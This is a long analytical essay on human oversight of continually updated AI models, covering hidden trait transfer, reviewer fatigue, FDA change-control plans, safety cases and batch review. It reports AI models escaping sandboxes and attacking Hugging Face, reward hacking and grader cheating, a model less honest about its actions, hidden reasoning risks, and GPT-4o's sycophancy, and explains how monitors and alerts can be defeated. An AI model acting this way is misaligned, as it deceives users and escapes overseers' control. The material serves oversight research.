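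How far this applies to a deployed model depends on how the developer trains it. The clearest results involve a teacher and a student that share a base, as is normal when a developer trains a new checkpoint on the previous one's output. But Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect in open models disappeared when training adjusted all the weights instead of using LoRA. The effect also depended on the system prompt. One student named wolves 50.4% of the time under the prompt used in its training, but only 12.9% without it, against 8.9% before any training. Cursor adjusts all of Composer's weights and rewards it for users' reactions, so Composer may not be very exposed. A service that fine-tunes customers' models with LoRA on model-written examples has more reason to worry.

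If a trait does get in, it can last. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) passed a love of owls down a chain of ten models, each a fresh copy of the base model trained only on numbers its predecessor had generated. The first student mentioned owls in 55.6% of its answers to questions about animals, and the tenth in 21.1%. A typical trait may fade sooner, since the researchers chose two of their three chains partly because much of the teacher's output passed the filter. When they removed the default system prompt, the tenth model no longer mentioned owls at all, but measurements of its internal activity still showed the trait. A reviewer who relied on one set of behavioural tests could therefore pass a model that would behave differently under another prompt.

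Reviewers can sometimes find a model's hidden traits by examining changes to its weights. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, recovered hidden animal preferences this way without knowing what to look for. They fine-tuned the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher. A hidden trait should change the weights by about the same amount each time, whereas the change from a skill should vary because the skill matters more for some tasks than for others. Suppose three datasets move the weights by 2, 6 and 10 units in a direction that represents a skill, and by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 units in a direction that represents a trait. The average is six times as large for the skill, but dividing each average by its variance gives about 0.6 for the skill and 150 for the trait, so the trait stands out. Egan and colleagues then exaggerated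 the change in the trait's direction until the model brought up its favourite animal in answers about other things.

The method always returns some direction, even when there is no trait to find, and the evidence for it so far comes from animal preferences in one small model. It also needs several training runs from the same starting point, while a routine update involves only one. A laboratory could use it to investigate a suspicious data source, but it would not help someone who has to approve the next checkpoint on a short deadline.

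### What repetition does to attention

Even with good test results, reviewers would have to make the same decision 1,752 times a year, and they would nearly always approve the update. People who supervise automated systems tend to defer to them (automation bias), especially when they can't keep up. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, point out that the problem is older than AI. They warn that some systems include people only "to check a box" and aren't designed to let them exercise judgement. In their view, oversight means little unless the person understands the system well enough to detect a failure.

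Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, can ask users for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

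Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore gave 1,053 paid testers coding tasks and replaced one permission request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

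Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making the classifier the default. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had nothing of their own to lose. An engineer protecting a company's main database would probably do better, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. But the drop during a session is hard to explain except by habit or tiredness.

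Claude Code also asks users to approve plans, which describe in words what it intends to do, and users reject 39% of them. Some of these users may have wanted something else, so the figure doesn't show that they were catching dangers. But it suggests that people will refuse a proposal when they can understand it and would prefer an alternative.

Code review at a software company is a closer match for checkpoint review, because skilled staff do it as part of their job. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) at a company whose technology chief had told engineers to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

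| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

As the workload grew, the typical reviewer approved roughly twice as many changes without comment but still wrote only about three reviews with comments a month. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar trend in open-source AI projects, where human reviewers now write fewer comments per line of changed code. Automated help may not restore the lost attention. In a survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no sign that using AI for review removed the difficulty of coping with the volume.

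At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise when people reviewed less, although this measure misses many defects. The automated reviews may have caught the serious errors, or many of the earlier human reviews may have caught little.

Permission requests take seconds to answer, so the evidence from Claude Code applies best to the one-minute reviews of personal copies. It would apply just as well if the developer saved on salaries by asking users to approve their own copy's update every morning. For a team that spends 40 hours on a checkpoint, the company's experience with code review is more relevant. It suggests that a firm that hired 39 reviewers and then doubled its pace of release, or cut the team in half, should expect more silent approvals. Unlike checkpoint reviewers, however, code reviewers can read the change itself.

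### Which sign-offs to keep

A sign-off is worth keeping if the reviewer can say in advance what would make them refuse. Reviewers can do this for a new reward. Someone reviewing Composer's original reward could have asked what a broken tool call would score compared with a failed attempt, and the answer would have revealed the loophole before training began. Reviewers can also do this for a new use or a looser release test, by asking what could now go wrong that the old rules prevented.

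Reviewers need to ask a different question before approving new training data if a model wrote the data. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracing where such data came from and testing the model that produced them. A reviewer should therefore ask for that model's test results, and refuse approval if nobody knows which model it was.

An AI system should need human approval for each change it proposes to its own weights, reward or training data. This satisfies the narrower reading of the Beijing red line, and reviewers can keep up as long as such proposals are as rare as they were in the experiment by Fan and colleagues. If the proposals become as frequent as routine updates, reviewers will have the same trouble giving each one enough attention.

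Individual sign-off on ordinary checkpoints makes sense when releases are weeks or months apart and reviewers see how the model's behaviour has changed. When there is a release every five hours, it is better to reserve sign-off for exceptions, such as releasing a checkpoint that failed an automatic test. A firm that still wants a signature on every checkpoint can copy Anthropic's experiment to test whether its reviewers catch bad ones. It can occasionally give them a checkpoint it knows to be bad, block it from reaching users, and count how often they reject it. If they approve most of these bad checkpoints, their time would be better spent on fewer, longer reviews.

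## Approving a plan for change in advance

When people cannot approve every checkpoint, they can still approve the process that produces them. The approver reads a plan once, and the developer may then release any checkpoint that follows it. US medical device regulators already work this way, and OpenAI has proposed a related approach for entire training runs. A plan for change only makes sense if the model should change after release, so the developer has to decide that first.

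### Locked, periodic or continuous

A developer can lock a model so that its weights stay the same while it is in service, update it periodically by replacing one tested checkpoint with another, or let it learn continuously. In practice, there are no sharp boundaries between these options. Afdideh and colleagues describe a range from retraining on all the data at once, which helps limit forgetting, through retraining on a recent window of data, to learning from new examples as they arrive.

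Locking a model keeps its test report valid and lets an investigator rerun the exact model that caused an accident. But a locked model does not adapt as the world changes. A locked coding assistant, for example, will keep recommending functions that a software library has since removed. Its conduct can also become outdated, since standards of safety or acceptable behaviour may shift.

Periodic updates deal with much of this. Suppose a coding assistant loses one percentage point of accuracy for every month since its last training, and retraining restores it. The average loss is then half the interval between updates:

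*yearly updates: 6 points*

*quarterly updates: 1.5 points*

*monthly updates: 0.5 points*

*daily updates: about 0.02 points*

Moving from yearly to monthly updates gains 5.5 points. Continuous learning could add at most another half point, but users would then be talking to a model that no one had tested.

That is the main argument for banning continuous learning. Cursor's five-hour cycle shows that a company can learn from users quickly and still test each checkpoint before release. A ban would also give staff time, between collecting data and using them, to notice that a group of users was trying to teach the model something harmful. The developer could still adapt the system to individual users through stored notes.

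The argument for periodic updates is weaker where conditions change within minutes. Lyft's matching algorithm has to respond to the drivers and passengers on the road now, and a daily update would probably come too late. The algorithm also has a narrow job with a measurable outcome, so its engineers can tell fairly soon whether it is getting worse. A general-purpose assistant has neither this urgency nor such a narrow, measurable job, so periodic updates seem the better default. A developer who wants continuous learning for an assistant should have to show how much the shorter delay helps.

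Periodic updating makes testing possible, but a model that gets a new checkpoint every week can change a great deal in a year. Someone still has to decide which updates may go out without a new approval.

### How the FDA approves changes before they happen

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices, including software that uses AI. A maker that significantly changes an authorised device normally has to apply again. This requirement suits a physical device such as a heart valve better than a model that its maker wants to retrain every few months.

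The FDA's answer is the predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which it reviews together with the device. The agency introduced the idea in a 2019 discussion paper. Congress later wrote it into law for all types of devices, and the FDA published draft guidance on AI in April 2023 and a final version in December 2024. The current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is dated August 2025. In *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar about the December 2024 version, FDA officials explained how a plan works. Plans are optional, and each has the same three parts, which can be illustrated with an imaginary program that finds fractures on X-rays.

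The description of modifications lists each change the maker plans and how well the program must perform afterward. For example, the maker might plan to retrain the program on images from two new brands of scanner and require that it still find at least 92% of fractures.

The modification protocol sets out which data the maker will collect for each change, how it will retrain the model, which tests the new version must pass and how the update will reach hospitals. The protocol must include separate methods and measures for every change in the description.

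In the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. Training on the new scanners might make the program worse on the old ones, so the maker would have to explain how its protocol guards against that, for example by reporting results for each scanner separately.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker checks whether each change is in the description and whether the maker has followed the protocol's methods and met its performance targets. If so, the maker records its analysis and releases the change without another FDA review.

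Under a plan approved in advance, an automatic update would have to pass the same tests as a manual one before it took effect. A device that adjusted itself after every patient would therefore have to run the whole test protocol after every patient. In practice, a device under such a plan would probably make a rapid series of tested updates rather than learn continuously in the strict sense.

If the retrained program finds only 90% of fractures, it fails the test and the plan doesn't cover the change. The maker can still try to release it, but must work out whether the change needs a new application. According to the FDA, it usually will, because plans are only for changes that would otherwise have needed one. The maker can also drop the change or retrain the program again. It can't simply lower the target to 90%, because changes to the plan itself generally need FDA review.

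A plan covers only the changes it lists. If it listed only new scanners, for example, it would not cover extending the X-ray program to finding tumours. A plan also applies to only one version of a device, so if the maker makes some other significant change, it has to apply again and have the plan reauthorised. The FDA's reviewers decide in each case whether a proposed change is suitable for a plan at all.

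Many devices reach the US market because they are substantially equivalent to an older device. If the older device has a plan, the new device must match the version that existed before any changes under the plan. This rule keeps the standard from drifting over a chain of comparisons, because a maker can't use a competitor's gradually altered product as its standard.

It is harder to judge how these plans have worked in practice than how they are designed. The FDA's summary of the guidance doesn't say how many devices have a plan or how many learn continuously. Afdideh and colleagues cite audits of past and current submissions that found a persistent lack of the technical details needed to evaluate a model's reliability and its changes. If those details are missing only from public documents, the FDA may still have seen them, but a hospital deciding whether to trust the next update has not.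 Makers also seem to have been unsure how much to disclose, since people commenting on the draft guidance asked the FDA what a device's labelling and public summary should say about its plan.

The EU's AI Act also allows for changes that a provider decided on before a system's first assessment, so the idea extends beyond American medicine.

### A specimen plan for a coding assistant

A plan for CodeBot, the imaginary coding assistant, could follow the FDA's structure. The plan would set its limits relative to a reference model, a fixed, fully evaluated checkpoint that the developer compares later ones against. All the numbers below are invented.

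| Part of the plan | Specimen text |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep CodeBot's suggestions up to date for professional programmers. |
| Permitted data | Users' reactions to CodeBot's suggestions in the past 60 days, from customers who have agreed. Professionals must supply at least 60%. No text from any other model. |
| May change | One set of LoRA weights, added to the base model. |
| May not change | The base weights, reward, graders, system prompt, output filter, tool permissions and tests. |
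| Procedure | At most one release a week. Each goes to 1% of users for a day before the rest receive it. |
| Fixed tests | 1,000 coding tasks, 500 harmful requests, and 500 harmless requests that sound alarming, all under two different system prompts. A team outside training keeps the tests secret. |
| Limits | Coding score at most 1 point below the reference model's. Complies with at most 3% of harmful requests. Refuses at most 10% of harmless ones. Offers an edit in 70% to 90% of requests. |
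| Main risks | Forgetting safe behaviour, refusing too much, and avoiding difficult work. The limits address each of these. |
| Failure | No release. Two failures in a row, or any serious behaviour that the tests do not cover, suspend the plan until the approver decides. |
| Expiry | After six months or 20 releases, whichever comes first. Renewal requires a full evaluation. |

The limits on harmful and harmless requests have to be applied together. In the forgetting experiment by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, the limit on harmful requests would have stopped Llama. Mistral, after training with reminders, would have met that limit but failed the one on harmless requests, because it refused so many of them.

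The plan would also have required sign-off for the repair to Composer's broken tool calls, because the reward may not change.

The specimen includes a limit on how often CodeBot offers an edit because of Composer's habit of asking questions, which Cursor discovered only after the fact. Somebody writing a plan before then would probably have left the limit out. They would have foreseen another checkpoint from the same process, but not how it would behave. For the same reason, the specimen doesn't cover other habits that nobody has seen yet.

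This is a bigger problem for an assistant than for the X-ray program. The program only has to detect whether a fracture is present, so its maker can list the ways it might get worse. People use a coding assistant for so many tasks that no list of tests will cover them all. This is why the clauses on suspension and expiry matter. Releases stop if staff find a behaviour that the tests miss, and at least every six months somebody has to write a new plan using what the company has learned.

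A real plan would need to be more precise than this one. For example, it would have to specify how the developer distinguishes a true decline from chance variation in test scores. Some rules would also be hard to enforce. CodeBot's developer can exclude text it knows another model wrote, but when a user rewrites a suggestion, the developer can't easily tell whether a rival assistant helped.

### Keeping some components fixed

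The example plan allows changes only to one set of weights added to the base model. The developer can restore the base model by removing those weights. Tests of the parts that don't change remain valid for those parts, and an approver can quickly see whether an engineer has changed anything the plan doesn't allow.

Even if a plan lets only a small part of a model change, the effect on the model's behavior can be large. In the toy model with two weights, the second round of training changed only the weight for technical language, yet the model began to answer the request for help with a weapon. A plan that froze the "weapons" weight and let the other change would have permitted every gradient step in that round.

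In the toy model, an approver could work out a safe range for the second weight. The model refuses when the two weights add up to more than 0.5, and the first stays at about 0.4, so the second has to stay above about 0.1. Nobody knows how to do this calculation for billions of interacting weights.

A table of weights in a language model might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA keeps these numbers fixed and trains two thin tables, one with 8 columns and the other with 8 rows, which together hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. The program then multiplies the thin tables into a full-size table and adds it to the original. Training so few numbers can therefore alter all 16.8 million values that the model uses. Afdideh and colleagues point to techniques that need even less computation, such as editing a stored fact or adjusting a model's internal signals as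 it runs, and can still change behaviour substantially.

Limiting which weights an update changes can backfire. In experiments by Nief and colleagues, hidden traits spread only under LoRA, which looks more cautious than adjusting all the weights. This is one reason the specimen plan rules out text from other models.

Fixed components give firmer protection when they sit outside the model. If CodeBot has no permission to delete files, no change to its weights gives it that permission. But this protection fails if the model can get around the barrier. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, an OpenAI research model in training gained limited internet access that it was not supposed to have on 20 September 2026, by exploiting a misconfigured part of the system that looks up internet addresses. The model had become more capable while the barrier had stayed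 the same.

A list of permitted components helps overseers keep updates orderly and trace who changed what, but limits on the model's behaviour have to come from testing each checkpoint.

### Approving a whole training run

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) describes changes one by one, which is difficult for a large training run because the model may pick up abilities that nobody listed. A safety case is instead a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Someone who approves a safety case accepts an argument about the whole run, including the gradient steps that nobody could describe beforehand.

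OpenAI adopted this idea after its models broke out of their testing environments in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, the company argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI was still working on the framework at the time.

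OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and incident investigations. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the technical recommendations include cleaning the training data so that models don't earn rewards for cheating, and adjusting graders to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. OpenAI also advises developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and to set thresholds for blocking a run. It recommends using checkpoints from the run to attack its containment, so that developers find gaps before the model in training does.

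IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* describes a process in which several senior managers, such as a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the safety case and can each veto the run. The leaders of the run are accountable for the safety case and the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews. Developers should also be able to trace everything they have used a misaligned model for, such as writing training data or grading other models, and undo the effects. This may be one of the more useful items on the list, given the research on hidden traits.

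Another September guideline pauses the affected run automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a related rule that OpenAI introduced in August. Staff who received an alert about a critical security boundary were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. That rule depended on someone to stop the run, so it would continue if staff missed the alert.

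But acknowledging an alert takes much less effort than investigating it. OpenAI wants monitors that miss very little, and such monitors usually raise many false alarms. Suppose a run involves 10,000 agent sessions a day and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of them. The person on call gets 100 false alerts a day, about one every 14 minutes, and can keep the run going by acknowledging each one without investigating it. The automatic pause therefore needs to be combined with the August rule, so that an alert someone has seen but can't explain also stops the run.

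The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's later use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, extends the approach to three stages. It too is the company's own description of itself. In the research stage, the company trains and tests a model in sealed-off environments with no live internet access. In internal deployment, employees use it for real work. In external deployment, people and organisations outside the company can use it. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. Early on, OpenAI relies mostly on containment and monitoring, because it can't yet be sure how the model will behave. As the model gets wider access, OpenAI relies more on its good behaviour and on controls in the surrounding system.

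There is some evidence that OpenAI will pause training or cancel a release for safety. After the escape on 20 September, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. It also scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and more inclined to push ahead with a task without asking. But OpenAI stopped the training because of an escape and the release because of internal tests, so neither decision shows that a safety case stopped a run.

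The three stages also fit a model that stops learning before people use it. A model that learned directly from its users would be in the first and last stages at once, and it could not learn this way while cut off from the internet. A developer can avoid this problem by collecting users' reactions first and training on them later in a sealed environment, much as Cursor's cycle separates use from training. Each new checkpoint would then need a review before it reached users, and if checkpoints came quickly, that review would have to follow a plan approved in advance.

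### When the author is also the judge

The FDA can refuse a plan written by a medical device maker, but OpenAI both writes its safety cases and decides whether they are good enough. Under the company's existing *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards for dangerous capabilities, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The November post follows this pattern. The same group may review the stage decisions, and the board committee oversees them.

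Giving each reviewer a veto helps if the reviewers think independently. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 50% chance of spotting a serious flaw in a safety case. If their judgements are independent, the chance that at least one spots it is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. If all three rely on the same summary from the training team and tend to miss the same things, the chance may be little better than 50%. They may also face the same pressure to stay on schedule, so a reviewer who sees the flaw could still keep quiet.

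That pressure has already arisen at OpenAI. Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two employees warned executives by email that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which carries reporting by The New York Times, says executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The account of the executives' response comes from employees who spoke anonymously, and a spokesman said the company takes security concerns seriously. The two employees who sent the warning had no veto, so the episode is an argument for the new rule, but it also shows the pressure a manager who used a veto would face.

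Writing a safety case may distort judgement. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* warns that people asked to build an argument for safety may reason towards that conclusion instead of assessing the risk. It also quotes the researcher Joshua Clymer, who expects most of the value to come from clearer thinking and says that working on safety cases improved his understanding of how to reduce risks from AI. Both effects seem plausible, and which is stronger may depend on whether the writer would lose anything if the safety case failed. Under OpenAI's guidelines, the people responsible for the safety case also lead the run.

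British regulators formally introduced safety cases for nuclear power in 1965. Engineers outside AI have seen some safety cases used merely to rubber-stamp decisions, which specialists call "paper safety". In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) complain that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without much of the practice. An aircraft engine is safe because of choices that engineers made throughout its design, and not only because it passed the final tests. Much of the work on AI safety cases instead argues that a finished model is safe because testers found nothing wrong with it. OpenAI's guidelines are better on this point because they apply during training. Feakins and colleagues would want the argument to begin even earlier, with decisions about whether to build a certain kind of model at all.

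A more basic objection is that nobody yet knows how to write a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, expects such cases to rest on unprincipled judgements. He argues that this, combined with heavy pressure to continue, would let companies carry on as before, but with official approval. He prefers direct limits, such as a ban on using models less than six months old for AI research. He is criticising a scheme in which outside auditors can halt a company whose case for deployment fails to convince them. Some of his criticisms, such as that the scheme acts too late, apply less to a review during training, but the objection about judgement still applies. It is weaker for a weekly update to a coding assistant, because the model is already in use and the approver can point to a reference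 model and a list of measured limits.

Outsiders now see some of the evidence at OpenAI. In November the company signed agreements with four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose staff will work inside it as "embedded assessors". According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, Apollo will examine four claims that would suit a safety case, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its reports, but cannot ask it to remove a finding for being unfavourable.

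Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but the access is narrower than that phrase suggests. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that there are no standards for such work yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangement, and that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees. Apollo has agreed to produce two reports for publication. These could make a weak safety case embarrassing, but they do not carry the FDA's power to refuse one.

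A smaller developer can give an outsider real power without opening its whole business to inspection. For the sample plan, it would be enough for someone who doesn't answer to the training team to keep the secret tests, run them on each checkpoint and hold the key needed to release it. Before approving the plan, that person should also ask its author which test result would persuade them to withdraw it, and should withhold approval if the author can't name one.

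## Reviewing updates in batches before release

Automatic tests can check each checkpoint against the limits in an approved plan, but they only measure what the plan's author thought of. In a batch review, people examine all the gradient steps or updates since the last review together and make one decision about them. They can spend days on the review instead of hours, and they can see changes too small to notice in any single update.

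### One review from start to finish

Suppose CodeBot's developer trains it every night on that day's feedback and releases one checkpoint a week. The reviewers first define the period under review by recording the last checkpoint they reviewed, the candidate for release, and the last day of data used to train it. Nobody trains the candidate further during the review, so that users receive the same model the reviewers tested.

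Next they list every change to the data, the graders and the code. Engineers tend to leave out changes that seem trivial, so a program should compare the current files with those from the previous review. They take any change to the objective out of the batch and send it for separate sign-off.

Even a complete list of edits won't show what they did. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that some training runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Anthropic tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the reasoning reached the reward function in around 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and the same error had gone unnoticed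 in two earlier models. Redwood thinks that reading 100 random examples of exactly what the grader received would probably have exposed the error, if the reader knew the reasoning shouldn't be there. It also suggests an automatic check that alters only the reasoning and tests whether the score changes.

The third step is therefore to read a sample of the training data, including what the grader saw. Automated checks help to choose the sample. Suppose the week produced a million examples and the checks flagged 10,000 of them. A random sample of 400 would contain about four flagged examples, so the reviewers instead read 200 flagged and 200 unflagged ones. They find 60 bad examples in the first group and two in the second. To estimate the total, they scale each group back up to its real size:

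*flagged: 30% of 10,000 = 3,000*

*unflagged: 1% of 990,000 = 9,900*

About 1.3% of the data is bad, and the checks passed more than three quarters of the bad examples. The second estimate is rough because it rests on two examples, but a team that read only flagged data would have had no estimate.

The audits in *Avalon-M1* (2026) show what such checks can look for in a reinforcement learning run with 147 training environments (simulated tasks with their own tools and graders). The auditors searched each session for signs of cheating, such as reading the grader's files or fetching code from the internet. They also looked for large clusters of sessions with exactly the same score, which usually meant that the model could earn that score by always giving the same answer. For the three highest-scoring sessions in each environment, they rebuilt the model's work from its edits and checked what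 it did. This last check is a good use of limited time because a successful cheat is likely to earn a very high score. The auditors confirmed every finding in the raw logs before acting on it.

The reviewers then run fixed and fresh tests on both the candidate and the reference model. Fixed tests let them compare results from week to week, but a model can improve on these tests without improving at anything else, for instance if users paste the questions into their conversations. Fresh tests guard against this by using questions the candidate has not seen. Suppose the reference model scores 80% on the fixed tests and 79% on the fresh ones, while the candidate scores 90% and 80%. The candidate has gained ten points on the fixed tests but only one on the fresh ones. Without the reference model's scores, the reviewers could not rule out that the candidate did worse on the fresh tests only because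 their questions were harder.

Scores leave out a good deal, so the reviewers should also read pairs of answers to the same requests, one from each model, without knowing which model wrote which. They should tolerate smaller differences when more updates will follow, since small losses add up.

If nothing so far rules the candidate out, the developer gives it to a small share of users, because real use exposes rare faults. A fault that affects one request in 10,000 would probably not appear in a test of 500 requests. If 1% of CodeBot's users send 50,000 requests in a day, it should appear about five times, though somebody still has to recognise it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed failures that the company's pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures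 into new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited access.

Finally, a named person decides whether to release the candidate, hold it back or return to an earlier checkpoint. The record should include the evidence that person saw, any objections from reviewers, and the reason for overruling each one. Ideally, this person is not also responsible for the release date.

### How often to review

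The simplest interval is a fixed amount of time. At one update every five hours, a weekly review covers about 34 updates, all of which may have reached users before anyone reviews them. The table below shows the effects of other intervals at that pace. It assumes that a review takes 120 person-hours however many updates it covers, that a reviewer works 1,800 hours a year, and that the team is just large enough to keep up. Each review then lasts as long as the interval, so a fault introduced at a random time stays in use for an average of one and a half intervals.

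| Interval | Updates covered | Reviewers needed | Average time a fault stays in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 5 | 24 | 1.5 days |
| Weekly | 34 | 3.5 | 10.5 days |
| Monthly | 146 | 0.8 | 46 days |

Weekly review needs far fewer people than the 39 required to examine every checkpoint separately, but ten days is a long time for a coding assistant to have a security fault. A larger team could shorten the review but not the wait for it to begin.

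A fixed interval also covers more training as a product grows. Jackson and colleagues say use of coding models has grown 10 to 100 times, so a weekly review at Cursor could now cover many times more data than when the company set it up. A developer can instead schedule reviews by amount of training, such as every five million conversations. But the amount of training is only a rough guide to how much the model has changed. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, DeepSeek-V3.1 became misaligned only after it had learned almost the whole task.

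The remaining option is to measure the change directly by running a short set of tests on every checkpoint. The developer calls a review when any result has moved by, say, two points since the last review. This would have caught Composer's habit of asking questions instead of editing, but it would miss changes in behaviour that the tests don't measure.

Each trigger fails in a different situation, so it makes sense to use all of them and hold a review when the first one is reached. OpenAI combines two triggers for a slower task, updating the reports it prepares under EU rules on its most capable models. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* says the company considers whether an update is needed at least every six months, and must revise the reports if further training changes a model's capabilities. *Avalon-M1* shows that much shorter intervals are feasible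 when programs do most of the reading. Its auditors held a round every one to three days, each covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions.

### Before release or after it

Reviewing updates before release can keep a bad checkpoint from reaching users, while reviewing them afterward can only shorten the time users spend with it, and only if the developer can restore an older checkpoint. The same staff could do either kind of review, so when a developer says it reviews updates weekly, outsiders should ask whether that happens before or after release.

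CodeBot's developer can easily review updates before release, since it ships one checkpoint a week anyway. This is harder for Cursor, which wants to train each version of Composer on reactions to almost the same version. If Cursor held back every checkpoint for a week, it would have to either train once a week or learn from reactions to a model that was up to 34 versions old.

One compromise is to give the five-hour checkpoints to a consenting 5% of users and keep everyone else on the last version that people reviewed. The data would still come from the version being trained, but there would be only a twentieth as much, and Jackson and colleagues say that even this kind of data is noisy and needs large batches. Collecting the usual amount could take Cursor 100 hours, or about four days, instead of five hours. That delay seems acceptable to avoid testing every checkpoint on all users at once.

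### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Review before release can miss serious problems. In April 2025, OpenAI ran several kinds of test on an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and had experts inspect it. The released model was so flattering that OpenAI had to withdraw the update within days. The company published two accounts of what went wrong.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how such updates came about. Engineers tested many small adjustments to the training separately, then combined them into one model and evaluated it for release. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which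 had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user approval is worth 0.5 for the honest answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. If approval makes up a share *w* of the total reward, the honest answer leads by

*(1 − w) × 0.2 − w × 0.4 = 0.2 − 0.6w*

A change that raises *w* from 0 to 0.2 leaves the honest answer ahead by 0.08, so it passes a test. A second change of the same size also passes when tested separately. Applying both raises *w* to 0.4, which puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.04. Testing the combined model can reveal this only if a test measures flattery.

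None of OpenAI's release tests did, although some of its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Results from the offline tests, which run on stored questions without real users, generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, the small group who tried the new model seemed to like it.

Expert testers had also talked to the model at length before release, in sessions that OpenAI informally called "vibe checks", and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The company had to choose between these impressions and the positive results, and it released the model.

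The New York Times described a clearer warning. According to The Decoder's summary, the team responsible for the model's tone found the new version too sycophantic and advised against releasing it, but management released it because users returned to it more often. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* says the newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. The accounts differ on how specific the warning was, but in both, people had doubts after using the model and managers gave more weight to the A/B test.

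That test was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI's A/B tests use measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had just added the same kind of rating to the reward. Because the model had been trained to win users' approval, its success in the test was little evidence that its answers were good for them.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday the company knew the model was not behaving as intended. It flattered people, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Staff changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the flattery quickly, and on Monday they started a rollback, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week, so even a trial on 1% of them would have involved five million people.

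The rollback was simple because GPT-4o was not learning between releases. A model updated on Composer's schedule could have produced 24 more checkpoints in those five days, each trained on reactions to the flattering version before it. Its developer would have had to discard those checkpoints and probably the data too.

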